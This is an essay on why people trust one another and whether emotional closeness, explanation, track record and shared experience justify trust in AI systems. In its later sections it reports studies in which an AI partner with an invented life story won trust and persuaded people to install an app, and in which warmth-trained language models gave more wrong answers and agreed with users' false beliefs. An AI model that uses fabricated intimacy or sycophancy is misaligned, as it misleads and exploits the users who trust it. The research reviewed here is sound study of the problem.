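# Why people trust one another, and whether the same grounds apply to AI systems

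## What trust is, and four grounds for it

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party that one cannot monitor or control, because one expects it to act well. A patient under anaesthetic trusts the surgeon, and parents who go out for the evening trust the babysitter. Most of what psychologists, economists and philosophers have learned about trust concerns trust between people. But people now also take advice from AI systems, especially large language models, which learn to produce language from large amounts of text. It is an open question whether the reasons people trust one another, which are sometimes good ones, also apply to these systems.

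The definition comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) centres it on vulnerability, meaning that someone who trusts has something to lose. The paper also treats trust as an attitude rather than an act, because people often behave as if they trust when they do not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, since she is then hardly taking a risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who punishes anyone who brings bad news is predictable, which is why nobody who knows him will risk bringing any.

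Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster *perceives* as acting with a will of their own, so it can cover more than human beings. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a review of trust in people and machines, describes a long line of findings that people apply social norms and stereotypes to computers, usually without noticing. A user can therefore trust a chatbot in this sense whether or not it actually has a will of its own.

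### Trust and reliance

People also depend on things and on other people without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant slept in one morning, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Their dependence on him was reliance, which means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will behave in a certain way, with no attitude towards its motives. For Baier, trust is dependence on another's good will, and the truster can feel betrayed when it fails.

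Trust and reliance often occur together. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in his own profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want his customers unharmed, at least when this requires no sacrifice from him. One way to tell trust from reliance is to ask whether the customer would feel betrayed if things went wrong. The test is rough, since a driver may curse a car that won't start, but on reflection few drivers would think the car had betrayed them.

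Baier counts dependence on someone as trust only if it is dependence on their good will, whereas Mayer and colleagues, in their organisational account, treat good will as one consideration among several. This difference seldom matters much between people, since most people bear others at least a little good or ill will. It matters a great deal with AI, and some philosophers conclude that people can rely on an AI system but never trust it. Users still adopt a trusting attitude towards AI systems, so we can ask what causes that attitude and whether it serves them well.

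### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make trust well placed. Earlier writers had each proposed between one and ten such qualities. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three, and noted that Aristotle had named much the same three as the sources of a speaker's credibility.

Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Acceptability matters because someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost is principled in a sense, but few people would say that person has integrity.

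To show why a truster needs to know about all three, Mayer and colleagues describe an employee deciding whether to tell a possible mentor about her mistakes. If the mentor is capable and honest but has no attachment to her, the mentor may use what she says to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company may tell the wrong person and damage her career. Baier gives a lighter example of misdirected good will, in which a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting, although the parents had left him in charge only of the child. Baier therefore analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another *with* something.

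Each of the three qualities is a matter of degree, and people can trust someone who is low in one of them. Mayer and colleagues consider a manager who has long looked after one employee but treats everyone else unfairly. The employee might reason that the manager has never failed her, or might worry that she will eventually be treated unfairly too. Her response depends partly on her propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs from person to person. Mayer and colleagues also expect the importance of each quality to change as a relationship develops. Integrity should count most at the start, because a newcomer can learn about it from others, whereas benevolence towards oneself takes time to observe.

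### The trust game

Many exchanges between people require one party to act first. A lender hands over money before the borrower repays it, and if no court, contract or reputation backs the borrower's promise, the lender can rely only on trust. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) turned this problem into an experiment that economists now call the trust game.

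Two strangers receive $10 each. The sender may pass any part of his $10, call it *M*, to the receiver. The experimenters triple it on the way, so that 3*M* arrives. The receiver then decides how much, *R*, to send back, and the game ends. The payoffs are:

- sender: 10 − *M* + *R*
- receiver: 10 + 3*M* − *R*

If the sender passes everything and the receiver returns $20, both go home with $20, twice what they started with. But the receiver doesn't have to return anything. The pair play only once and never learn each other's identity, and even the experimenters cannot match a decision to a person, which rules out reputation and punishment. A receiver who cares only about money keeps all of it. A sender who foresees this passes nothing, and they miss out on $20 they could have shared.

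Real players behaved differently. Of 32 senders, 30 passed something, $5.16 on average, and five passed the full $10. Returns varied widely. According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, about four in ten of the 28 receivers whose sender passed more than $1 returned more than the sender had given up, and about as many returned a dollar or nothing. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average and those who passed $10 got back $10.20, but the average return over all amounts was $4.66, fifty cents less than the average amount passed.

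The willingness to send money has proved robust. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, gave players a questionnaire that prompted them to think strategically, and were surprised that the players did not send less. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent varied with the region and with details of the set-up, including whether the other player was simulated.

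Sending money seems to be mostly an act of trust. Chaudhuri and Gangadharan, in *Gender Differences in Trust and Reciprocity*, asked senders in Melbourne how much they expected to get back, and those who expected more tended to send more (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). But Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that the return across studies is around zero, so people who sent money only to make a profit would keep making bad investments. They suggest that kindness is part of the explanation. The Melbourne participants also played both roles, and the amount a person sent was barely related to the share that person returned (a correlation of 0.14, which could easily be chance), so trusting readily and deserving trust seem to be separate traits.

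In a second version, Berg and colleagues showed new players a summary of what the first group had done. Senders passed about as much as before, $5.36, but now received $6.46 back. Hearing how others had behaved seems to have changed the receivers more than the senders, though the evidence for this is thin, with only 28 pairs. In a later replication, *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) passed such reports down through successive groups of players and found that behaviour became more uniform, but less clearly than in the original data.

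### Four grounds

Outside the laboratory, people usually have more information to help them decide whether to trust someone. A ground of trust is a feature of a person or relationship that leads someone to trust. Varun Grover's short essay *Quick Thoughts on Whether We Can Ever Trust AI* lists four grounds that might explain why anyone trusts a human being.

Emotional connection is a feeling of closeness to another party, including the sense that they care. It can lead to trust even without competence or argument. For example, a man might tell his sister about a debt because he feels that she cares about him, even though she is bad with money, has never been in debt and couldn't explain what she would do in his place.

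Elicited reasoning means the reasons a party gives when asked to explain its choices or claims. The truster can inspect these reasons without knowing anything else about whoever gives them. For example, a mechanic at an unfamiliar garage tells a driver that her brakes need work. When she asks why, the mechanic takes off the wheel and shows her the worn pad beside a new one, and she agrees to the repair.

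One ground for trust is a record of accurate advice. The adviser need not be likeable or forthcoming. If a gruff man has predicted late frosts correctly for ten springs, his neighbours will cover their tomatoes when he covers his, even if he won't say how he does it.

Shared social experience means having lived through the same events or circumstances as the other party, or having belonged to the same groups, usually with both knowing it. It can lead people to trust each other even when they have just met. For example, a former soldier at a railway station might lend a stranger the fare home because they discover they served at the same remote base in the same winter.

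These cases are artificially simple, since all four grounds are usually present at once in a long friendship. Psychologists often sort trust more coarsely, into an affective kind based on care and a cognitive kind based on judged competence. The four grounds help explain why the trust game is such a hard test. Its senders had no bond with the receiver, could not ask for reasons and had seen no record. They did have a trace of the fourth ground, since everyone in the first sessions was an undergraduate at the University of Minnesota. Berg and colleagues suggested that a report on earlier players might work by strengthening identification with the group.

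Grover then pairs each ground with a feature of AI systems that developers are improving.

| Ground of trust | Feature of AI | Why the user believes the system, according to Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | Empathy | The user feels a connection with it |
| Elicited reasoning | Explainability | The user understands its rationale |
| Accurate advice | Training | Its advice is accurate |
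| Shared social experience | Context | It is grounded in the user's world |

Grover uses "training" to mean better data, models and ethical principles, which reduce hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and improve predictions. He uses "context" to mean mainly the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. He expects progress in all four areas and concludes that "if all four improve, so will our trust in AI." He does not expect complete trust, because a system can behave erratically when a question is far from its training data, as when someone asks a medical model about sports, and because people can use AI to deceive on a larger scale, such as with fake images and videos. Still, his central claim is clear enough to test by examining each ground separately.

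### Causes of trust and evidence of trustworthiness

Grover's conclusion may be a prediction that people will trust an AI system more if it has these four features, or a claim that they will have better reason to trust it. He says the features improve "believability", which fits the first reading. The second does not follow from the first. In their model, Mayer and colleagues were careful to explain trust by the ability, benevolence and integrity that the truster *perceives*, which the trusted party may not have.

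A ground can cause trust without being good evidence of trustworthiness. A confidence trickster's warmth often causes a great deal of trust but is no evidence that he deserves any. Conversely, a hospital's published complication rates may be excellent evidence about its surgeons but have little effect on most patients' trust. Each ground therefore raises two questions, which need different studies. To learn whether a ground causes trust, a researcher can vary it and measure how much people trust. To learn whether it is good evidence, the researcher has to compare trustworthy and untrustworthy parties and count how often it occurs in each group.

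The likelihood ratio measures the second comparison. It is the rate at which a sign appears in trustworthy parties divided by the rate at which it appears in untrustworthy ones. Suppose that 80% of the people in a group are trustworthy in the matter at hand, treating trustworthiness as a yes-or-no property for simplicity. If 90% of the trustworthy people and 30% of the others give a frank answer to an awkward question, the likelihood ratio for that sign is 90/30, or 3.

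In a group of 1,000, then, 800 people are trustworthy and 720 of them show the sign. Of the other 200, 60 show it. Someone who meets a person with the sign is dealing with one of 780 people, of whom 720 are trustworthy, and 720/780 is about 92%. The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 12 to 1, which is again about 92%.

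Seeing the sign raises the probability that someone is trustworthy by only 12 percentage points, because it was already 80%. Not seeing the sign lowers it much further, to about 36%, because only 80 of the 220 people without the sign are trustworthy. In a group where only 20% are trustworthy, the same sign with the same ratio raises the probability to about 43%, so a truster who trusted everyone who showed it would be wrong more often than right.

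Now suppose the untrustworthy people learn to give frank-sounding answers, until 90% of them do too. The ratio falls to one, and a person who sees the sign should still think the chance is 80%. A ground can therefore lose its value as evidence and still inspire as much trust as before, and the truster may not notice any change. The percentages also describe a particular population. Someone who has learned from years among people how often frankness goes with honesty still has to find out separately how often it does in AI systems.

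## Emotional connection between people

Emotional connection, the first of the four grounds, mainly supports trust in a person's benevolence, because someone who feels a bond with another person usually feels that this person cares about them. Such a bond differs from liking, since a man may enjoy a colleague's jokes while knowing that the colleague wouldn't help him move house. It also differs from a good mood, which need not concern anyone in particular, and from a belief that someone is competent, which doesn't require warmth, as when patients choose a surgeon they dislike.

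The bond is the truster's own feeling, so a fan can feel close to a singer who has never heard of her. This feeling affects trust. *Probing the Links Between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion*, a survey experiment, found that perceived goodwill raises trust partly through people's feelings towards the person who shows it. Feelings played a smaller part when people expected good behaviour because of social constraints or the other person's own interests.

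### Trust as optimism

The philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that trust is an emotional attitude. On her account, trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill and competence in some matter, and expecting them to respond well to the thought that someone is counting on them. This optimism need not come from weighing evidence, but it affects how the truster interprets evidence, much as a person who is afraid of burglars hears footsteps in the creaks of an old house. Jones writes that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and warns that a truster can be fooled as a result. Distrust has the opposite effect, so a suspicious man whose friend arrives late may conclude that she doesn't care about his feelings.

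Consider a mother whose sixteen-year-old son says he spent the evening studying at a friend's house. His jacket smells of smoke, the friend's father mentions that he hasn't seen the boy for weeks, and $20 is missing from her purse. She supposes that someone in the friend's family smokes, that the father works late, and that she spent the money herself and forgot. Each explanation is plausible, but a stranger who heard all three would be suspicious.

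The mother's mistake is to dismiss each sign separately, so that they never add up. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that her son is honest with her, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that each of the three signs is independently twice as likely if he is lying. Together, the signs should cut the odds to 9 to 8, or about 53%, but she stays at 90%. Her high opinion of him at the start was reasonable, because she has known him for sixteen years, and anyone with that much history should read a single odd sign charitably.

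Jones's account fits this part of the case well. But a benevolent person can still lie, even to close family. The son may love his mother and lie because he can't bear to disappoint her. Her optimism about his goodwill would then be correct, but she would still be wrong about where he was.

It is also doubtful that trust always needs optimism. A father might lend the car to a daughter who has lied about it before, hoping that being trusted will make her more reliable. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the father may feel more hope than confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Jones later revised her view of optimism.

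### How closeness forms

People usually become close by taking turns telling each other things that are a little more personal each time. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) turned this pattern into a 45-minute procedure that psychologists now call Fast Friends. They paired students in a large psychology class with classmates they didn't know, avoiding pairs who disagreed about anything either thought very important. Each pair received an envelope of slips with questions and small tasks. The partners took turns reading a slip aloud, and then both answered the question or did the task.

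Some pairs received 36 slips with tasks that grew more personal. Early on, the partners named the dinner guest they would most like to have. Later they described their most terrible memory, and near the end they recalled the last time they had cried in front of someone. The other pairs made small talk about subjects such as last Halloween and the merits of artificial Christmas trees. Everyone then moved away from their partner and rated how close they felt, partly by choosing among drawings of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. Across 50 pairs, closeness averaged 4.06 out of 7 after the personal tasks and 3.25 after small talk. The gap is 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

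In two further studies, with 71 and 69 pairs, Aron and colleagues varied other parts of the procedure. Whether the partners agreed on important matters or expected to like each other made no clear overall difference, which was surprising because earlier research had found that similarity and expected liking both increase attraction. Whether the instructions mentioned getting close also made little difference.

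The feeling could be quite strong. Over the three studies, new partners chose circles with more overlap than about 30% of similar students had chosen for the closest relationship in their lives. Aron and colleagues point out that the students may have used the scale differently for a classmate than for a girlfriend or a mother. Seven weeks after the last study, 57% of the 58 pairs who could be followed up had talked again and 35% had done something together. There was no comparison group, though, and classmates might have talked anyway.

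Aron and colleagues doubted that 45 minutes could produce loyalty or commitment, and they measured closeness, not trust. Few later studies have compared the procedure with other activities, according to *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure*. In the original study, chance decided which pairs got the personal tasks, so the extra closeness came from the tasks and not from the partner's character. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to confide and in whom, and later they find out whether the other person kept it private. They learn a good deal about a friend this way, whereas the Fast Friends procedure produced much of the feeling of closeness without that information.

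### Frank's argument for trusting emotions

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank made a serious argument, with four premises, that feelings are still evidence.

1. Many profitable dealings give somebody a chance to cheat without being caught. A purely selfish partner who handles the cash alone will steal some, so nobody who knows what he is like will go into business with him.
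2. Emotions can make people act against their short-term interest. Guilt makes stealing unpleasant even when nobody would find out, and anger can make a victim pursue a cheat at a cost greater than the original loss.
3. These emotions bring material rewards only if other people can recognise them in advance. An honest person whom nobody can tell from a thief gets no better offers than the thief does.
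4. People can recognise them, at least roughly, because emotions show in the face, voice and posture, which are hard to control on purpose.

Frank concluded that visible emotion is evidence that a person is committed to acting honestly, even when cheating would benefit them. This doesn't require anyone to calculate, and someone who decided to feel guilty for commercial reasons would not really be feeling guilt.

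A game called the prisoner's dilemma shows why recognition is so important. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Frank later used in an experiment, both get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that a share *c* of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. Their average earnings are:

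- cooperators: 2*c*
- defectors: 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*

Defectors are a dollar ahead whatever the value of *c*. But if cooperators could recognise each other and play only among themselves, they would get $2 each, while defectors would get $1 each. Frank expected a lasting mixture of honest and dishonest people, because if nearly everyone were honest, people would stop checking, and someone who could fake the signs of honesty would do well again.

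### How well people read each other

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the argument in 1993. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. They knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who planned to defect had a good reason to seem friendly. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

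The result has held up, but the effect is small. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined the original data with two later experiments and three new ones, one of which found no ability to predict cooperation. Overall, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected (plausible range 1.34 to 3.57), though the results differed a good deal between experiments. Players also expected cooperation more often than they got it.

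An odds ratio of 2.19 is far too small for cooperators to find only each other. If people predict cooperation from 65% of the defectors they meet, this ratio implies that they predict it from about 80% of the cooperators, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable prediction is only about 1.2. If 70% of all players cooperate, a player whom someone expects to cooperate has about a 74% chance of doing so, compared with 70% for a player picked at random. An unfavourable prediction is more useful, since it lowers the chance to about 57%.

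The experiments also don't show that people were reading emotions. The players talked, often about the game, and may have learned more from what their partners promised than from their faces. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, because everyone believed them. Predictions seem less accurate when people watch a video or don't know that a game is coming.

Research on lie detection comes closer to testing whether feelings are hard to hide. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so a truth was only about 1.15 times as likely to be believed as a lie.

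Other findings in the same review cast doubt on Frank's fourth premise. People judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also looked more deceptive, perhaps because an honest person under pressure can look as anxious as people expect a liar to look. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) likewise found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), so honest people who fumble their words may be disbelieved. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that individuals hardly differed in accuracy and that experienced judges did no better than others.

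Frank's defenders can fairly reply that these tests were brief. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and Bond and DePaulo excluded people who already knew each other. A disposition to feel guilty might take months to show. But Frank's argument was supposed to explain how people can recognise honest partners before dealing with them, when they often have only a short meeting to go on. In that situation, visible feeling is some evidence of commitment, though weak.

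### Feelings with the wrong cause

A person can also feel warmly towards someone for reasons that have nothing to do with that person. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and Believing*, recruited 120 people at a railway station and had each write about the situation that had made them happiest, saddest or angriest in their lives. In what appeared to be a separate study, the participants then rated a coworker or acquaintance on questions such as whether the person would repay a $40 loan. Average trust was 5.78 out of 7 after happy memories, 5.06 after sad ones and 4.05 after angry ones. None of the stories clearly involved the person being rated.

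In another experiment by Dunn and Schweitzer, anger reduced trust and gratitude increased it, but guilt, though also unpleasant, produced nearly the same trust ratings as pride. They argue that because anger and gratitude are feelings about somebody else, people more easily mistake them for a reaction to the person they are judging. The effect disappeared when participants noticed where the emotion came from or knew the other person very well. A good mood is therefore most likely to mislead people about new acquaintances, about whom they have the least other evidence.

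Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once seemed to offer an even more direct way to increase trust. In 2005 a team that included the economist Ernst Fehr reported that men who inhaled it as a nasal spray became more trusting in the trust game. The finding became famous, but later results were inconsistent. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, run with Fehr, of 677 men in Germany and Belgium. The results did not support the main hypothesis, that oxytocin would increase trust among men who had briefly met before the game. There was a possible effect among generally distrustful men who played without meeting.

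Kroll et al. then combined 211 new participants with 321 from the earlier test and found no meaningful effect, and no sign that a person's usual level of trust made a difference. However, the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) describes a newer study by Fehr and others of 359 distrustful men, in which those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those who received a placebo. The researchers had stated this hypothesis beforehand, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. It supports an effect on distrustful men, but not the original idea that oxytocin makes people generally more trusting.

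Whatever the size of these effects, a change in the truster is not evidence about the other person. Remembering the birth of a child may lead someone at a railway station to trust a coworker more, but it does not make the coworker more likely to repay a loan. Nor does a hormone inhaled by the sender in the trust game make the stranger more honest.

Romance fraud is more dangerous because the fraudster produces the feeling on purpose. Victims of confidence and romance fraud reported losing $929 million in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Typically, the fraudster writes every day for weeks, confides a bereavement or an unhappy childhood, takes a close interest in the victim's life, and then claims to need money for an emergency. The sequence resembles the Fast Friends procedure, except that the fraudster is lying. Written messages also hide most of the signals that Frank's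 argument depends on, such as blushing. Once the victim is optimistic about the other person's goodwill, they may see a cancelled video call as bad luck instead of a warning sign.

The FBI's total leaves out victims who never reported their losses. It also can't be used to estimate how often affection between people who meet online is false, because it doesn't count sincere relationships. But it does show that people can feel a bond strong enough to cost them their savings even when the other person has no goodwill towards them. If fraudsters declare their love sooner and more often than sincere people do, an early declaration is evidence against sincerity and should make the recipient less trusting.

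### What a bond is evidence of

A bond is good evidence of goodwill when it has grown out of sacrifices made over time. A friend who has kept secrets, sat in hospital waiting rooms and lent money without mentioning it again has passed up many chances to behave badly. A fraudster can imitate this for six weeks, but would rarely gain enough to keep it up for twenty years. The history behind a bond is better evidence than the strength of the feeling, which 45 minutes of personal questions can also increase.

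It is less clear that knowing people makes us better at predicting them. In one of the experiments that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, the few players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In another, acquaintances did no better than chance. Both groups were too small to settle the question. A prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory is also an unusual setting for friends, and people who know how a friend behaves in a crisis may not know how he will behave when a few dollars are at stake.

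The goodwill is also directed at a particular person and need not extend to anyone else. It does not guarantee honesty either. Bond and DePaulo note that people often tell polite lies in everyday life, and someone who cares about a friend may have more reason than a stranger to spare her feelings.

A bond is evidence of competence only if the shared history includes the skill in question. A father who would give his life for his daughter may not know whether the mole on her arm is dangerous, and may tell her it's nothing because he can't bear to think otherwise. His love does make him more likely to drive her to a dermatologist.

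## Emotional connection with an AI system

People can feel close to an AI system, and researchers have measured this with some of the methods they use to study closeness between strangers. It is less clear whether users can learn anything about the system from that feeling, because developers can train a model to sound warm.

### Fast Friends with a language model

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies, with 492 students in total, that adapted the Fast Friends procedure into an online text exchange. Each participant answered eight questions, either small talk or personal ones such as what they valued most in a friendship. After each answer, they read a partner's reply to the same question. The partner seemed to be typing at the same time, but the researchers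 had collected every reply beforehand. Six real students wrote some of the replies, and a Google language model, PaLM 2, generated the rest in February 2024 by creating six fictional students and answering as them.

In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. After the personal questions, those who had read the model's replies rated their closeness at 4.48 on a nine-point scale of overlapping circles, compared with 3.85 for those who had read human replies. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. The two groups did not clearly differ after small talk.

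The likely reason is self-disclosure. The fictional students used more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.24). Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a listener may misuse what they reveal, whereas no similar risk restrains a model. A student who tells a stranger about the worst year of her life shows some trust by taking a small risk. The fictional students' disclosures are weaker evidence of trust because their experiences were invented and sharing them carried no risk.

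In the second study, the researchers told another 170 participants that their partner was an AI, which was true for about half of them, and gave them the personal questions. Their closeness averaged 3.72, compared with 4.17 among people who answered the same questions believing their partner was human, and their answers were about 8% shorter. Their closeness still rose by about a point during the exchange.

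The replies were prepared in advance, so they could not respond to anything a participant wrote. A chatbot that remembers a user's answers and asks about them might produce a stronger bond. The studies also do not show how far closeness leads to trust. Participants played a trust game afterwards, but the researchers dropped the measure because it varied too little, as 47% of participants sent the maximum amount.

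### A friend who did not exist

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, measured trust as part of an investigation into AI and romance scams. For a week, 22 people exchanged platonic messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person the researchers had trained for the role, and the other was a language model. At the end, participants reported more trust in the AI partner, and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of this small group, or about ten people, and the human partner persuaded 18%, or about four.

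The participants came mostly from a university and had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas real scam targets make no such agreement. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so some of the gap may be due to the apps. The human partners had only six hours of training and took part as a regular work duty, so they may have been less attentive than a practised fraudster or a model. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one described it as "a very good listener."

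Several participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but a simple excuse usually satisfied them. One said after the debriefing, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Some participants trusted the AI enough to act on that trust, although it was based on a fictional life story.

### Knowing that it is a machine

Most people who confide in a chatbot know that it is a machine. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week, drawing on two weeks of diaries, chat transcripts and long interviews. Nine had gradually started using it for support after using the same system for other things. Eleven said their habit had grown along with a feeling of closeness. One participant said the AI had no face, body or real emotions, but was perhaps a best friend.

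Some of their reasons for trusting a chatbot would be strange reasons to trust a friend. Seventeen felt safer because it would not judge them or repeat what they had told it, and one said it "can't form opinions about you." Seventeen also came to trust it by learning to shape its replies, and one of them liked it "because I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond." A friend's encouragement is valuable partly because he might have withheld it. Encouragement that a user has taught a chatbot to give may still be comforting, but it is poor evidence that the user is doing well.

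All 24 people valued the convenience, and many mentioned that the chatbot was always available. A friend who answers the phone at three in the morning gives up sleep to do it, and sacrifices like this make an old friendship good evidence of trustworthiness. A long history with a chatbot lacks that evidence because the chatbot gives up nothing by answering.

Twenty-one participants described themselves as in control of the conversation, and many said they judged the answers for themselves. Twelve worried that the system told people what they wanted to hear. The researchers recruited current, frequent users, so the study did not include people who had tried a chatbot and found it cold or useless.

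### Warm wording and the decision to act

A user may enjoy a chatbot's sympathy and still ignore its advice. For a student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) asked 227 Americans to read a conversation in which a woman named Anna consults a chatbot about a security alert or about wearing a mask on the bus. Some read a terse list of steps. Others read a reply in which the chatbot gave similar steps but also expressed sympathy and asked Anna what worried her. Participants then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they would be to follow its advice in her place.

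The sympathetic version raised affect-based trust, which rests on care, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When Anna's situation was low-risk, participants with more of this trust were also more willing to follow the advice. When it was high-risk, affect-based trust made no clear difference. Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted willingness in both cases. Su varied the wording but only measured trust, so participants may have rated the chatbot as more caring because they already liked the advice. They also barely noticed the difference in supportiveness between the two versions, and they had nothing at stake. If the pattern holds, warmth matters most in small decisions, and people facing larger ones look for signs of competence.

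### Training a model to be warm

Warmth would be harmless, and perhaps useful, if it left the content of the advice unchanged. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models, from a small open one (Llama-8b) to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the result, meaning they trained it a little further. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

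The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions from four standard tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm versions made more errors on every test.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
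| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. When they added personal remarks to the questions, the gap widened to 11.9 points if the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points if the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The warm versions were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. When questions included one, their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In this experiment, warmth reduced accuracy most when users expressed sadness, and people who confide their sadness to a chatbot may be the most likely to feel a bond with it.

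Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers looked for other explanations for the rise in errors. Except in the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, and all the warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar effect to warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

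The experiment shows what can happen when someone deliberately retrains a finished model to sound warmer, but not that the warmest chatbot on the market is the least accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial developers may use more sophisticated methods. The warm style also involved more than tone. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints the rewriting instructions, which required replies to keep every fact intact but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn to agree with people as well as to comfort them.

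### Warmth without the errors

Later researchers dispute how much of the damage comes from warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the training set with more conversations, 15,870 in all. They trained one version of each of three models on warm replies and another on the original replies with no change of tone, a comparison the earlier experiment lacked. The neutral training often did as much harm. A Llama model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. A DeepSeek model's arithmetic score fell from 82% to 59% after warm training and to 55% after neutral training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

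This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where the cold versions learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and lost almost no accuracy. But the cold replies were also rewrites, and their concise style may have suited factual tests better than the original replies did. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which may have pulled their models further from their earlier training. The two experiments suggest that retraining on casual conversation can itself cause errors, and that the style of the replies can reduce or increase them.

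Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller training set whose subjects matched the tests. With warm replies throughout, the Llama model kept its TruthfulQA score and lost only one point in arithmetic. But all three models did worse on an honesty test, which measures whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Their scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and direct or firm ones elsewhere, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. All three were higher than with uniform warmth, but two were still below the original scores. The training examples came from the same collections as many of the tests, so some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the material.

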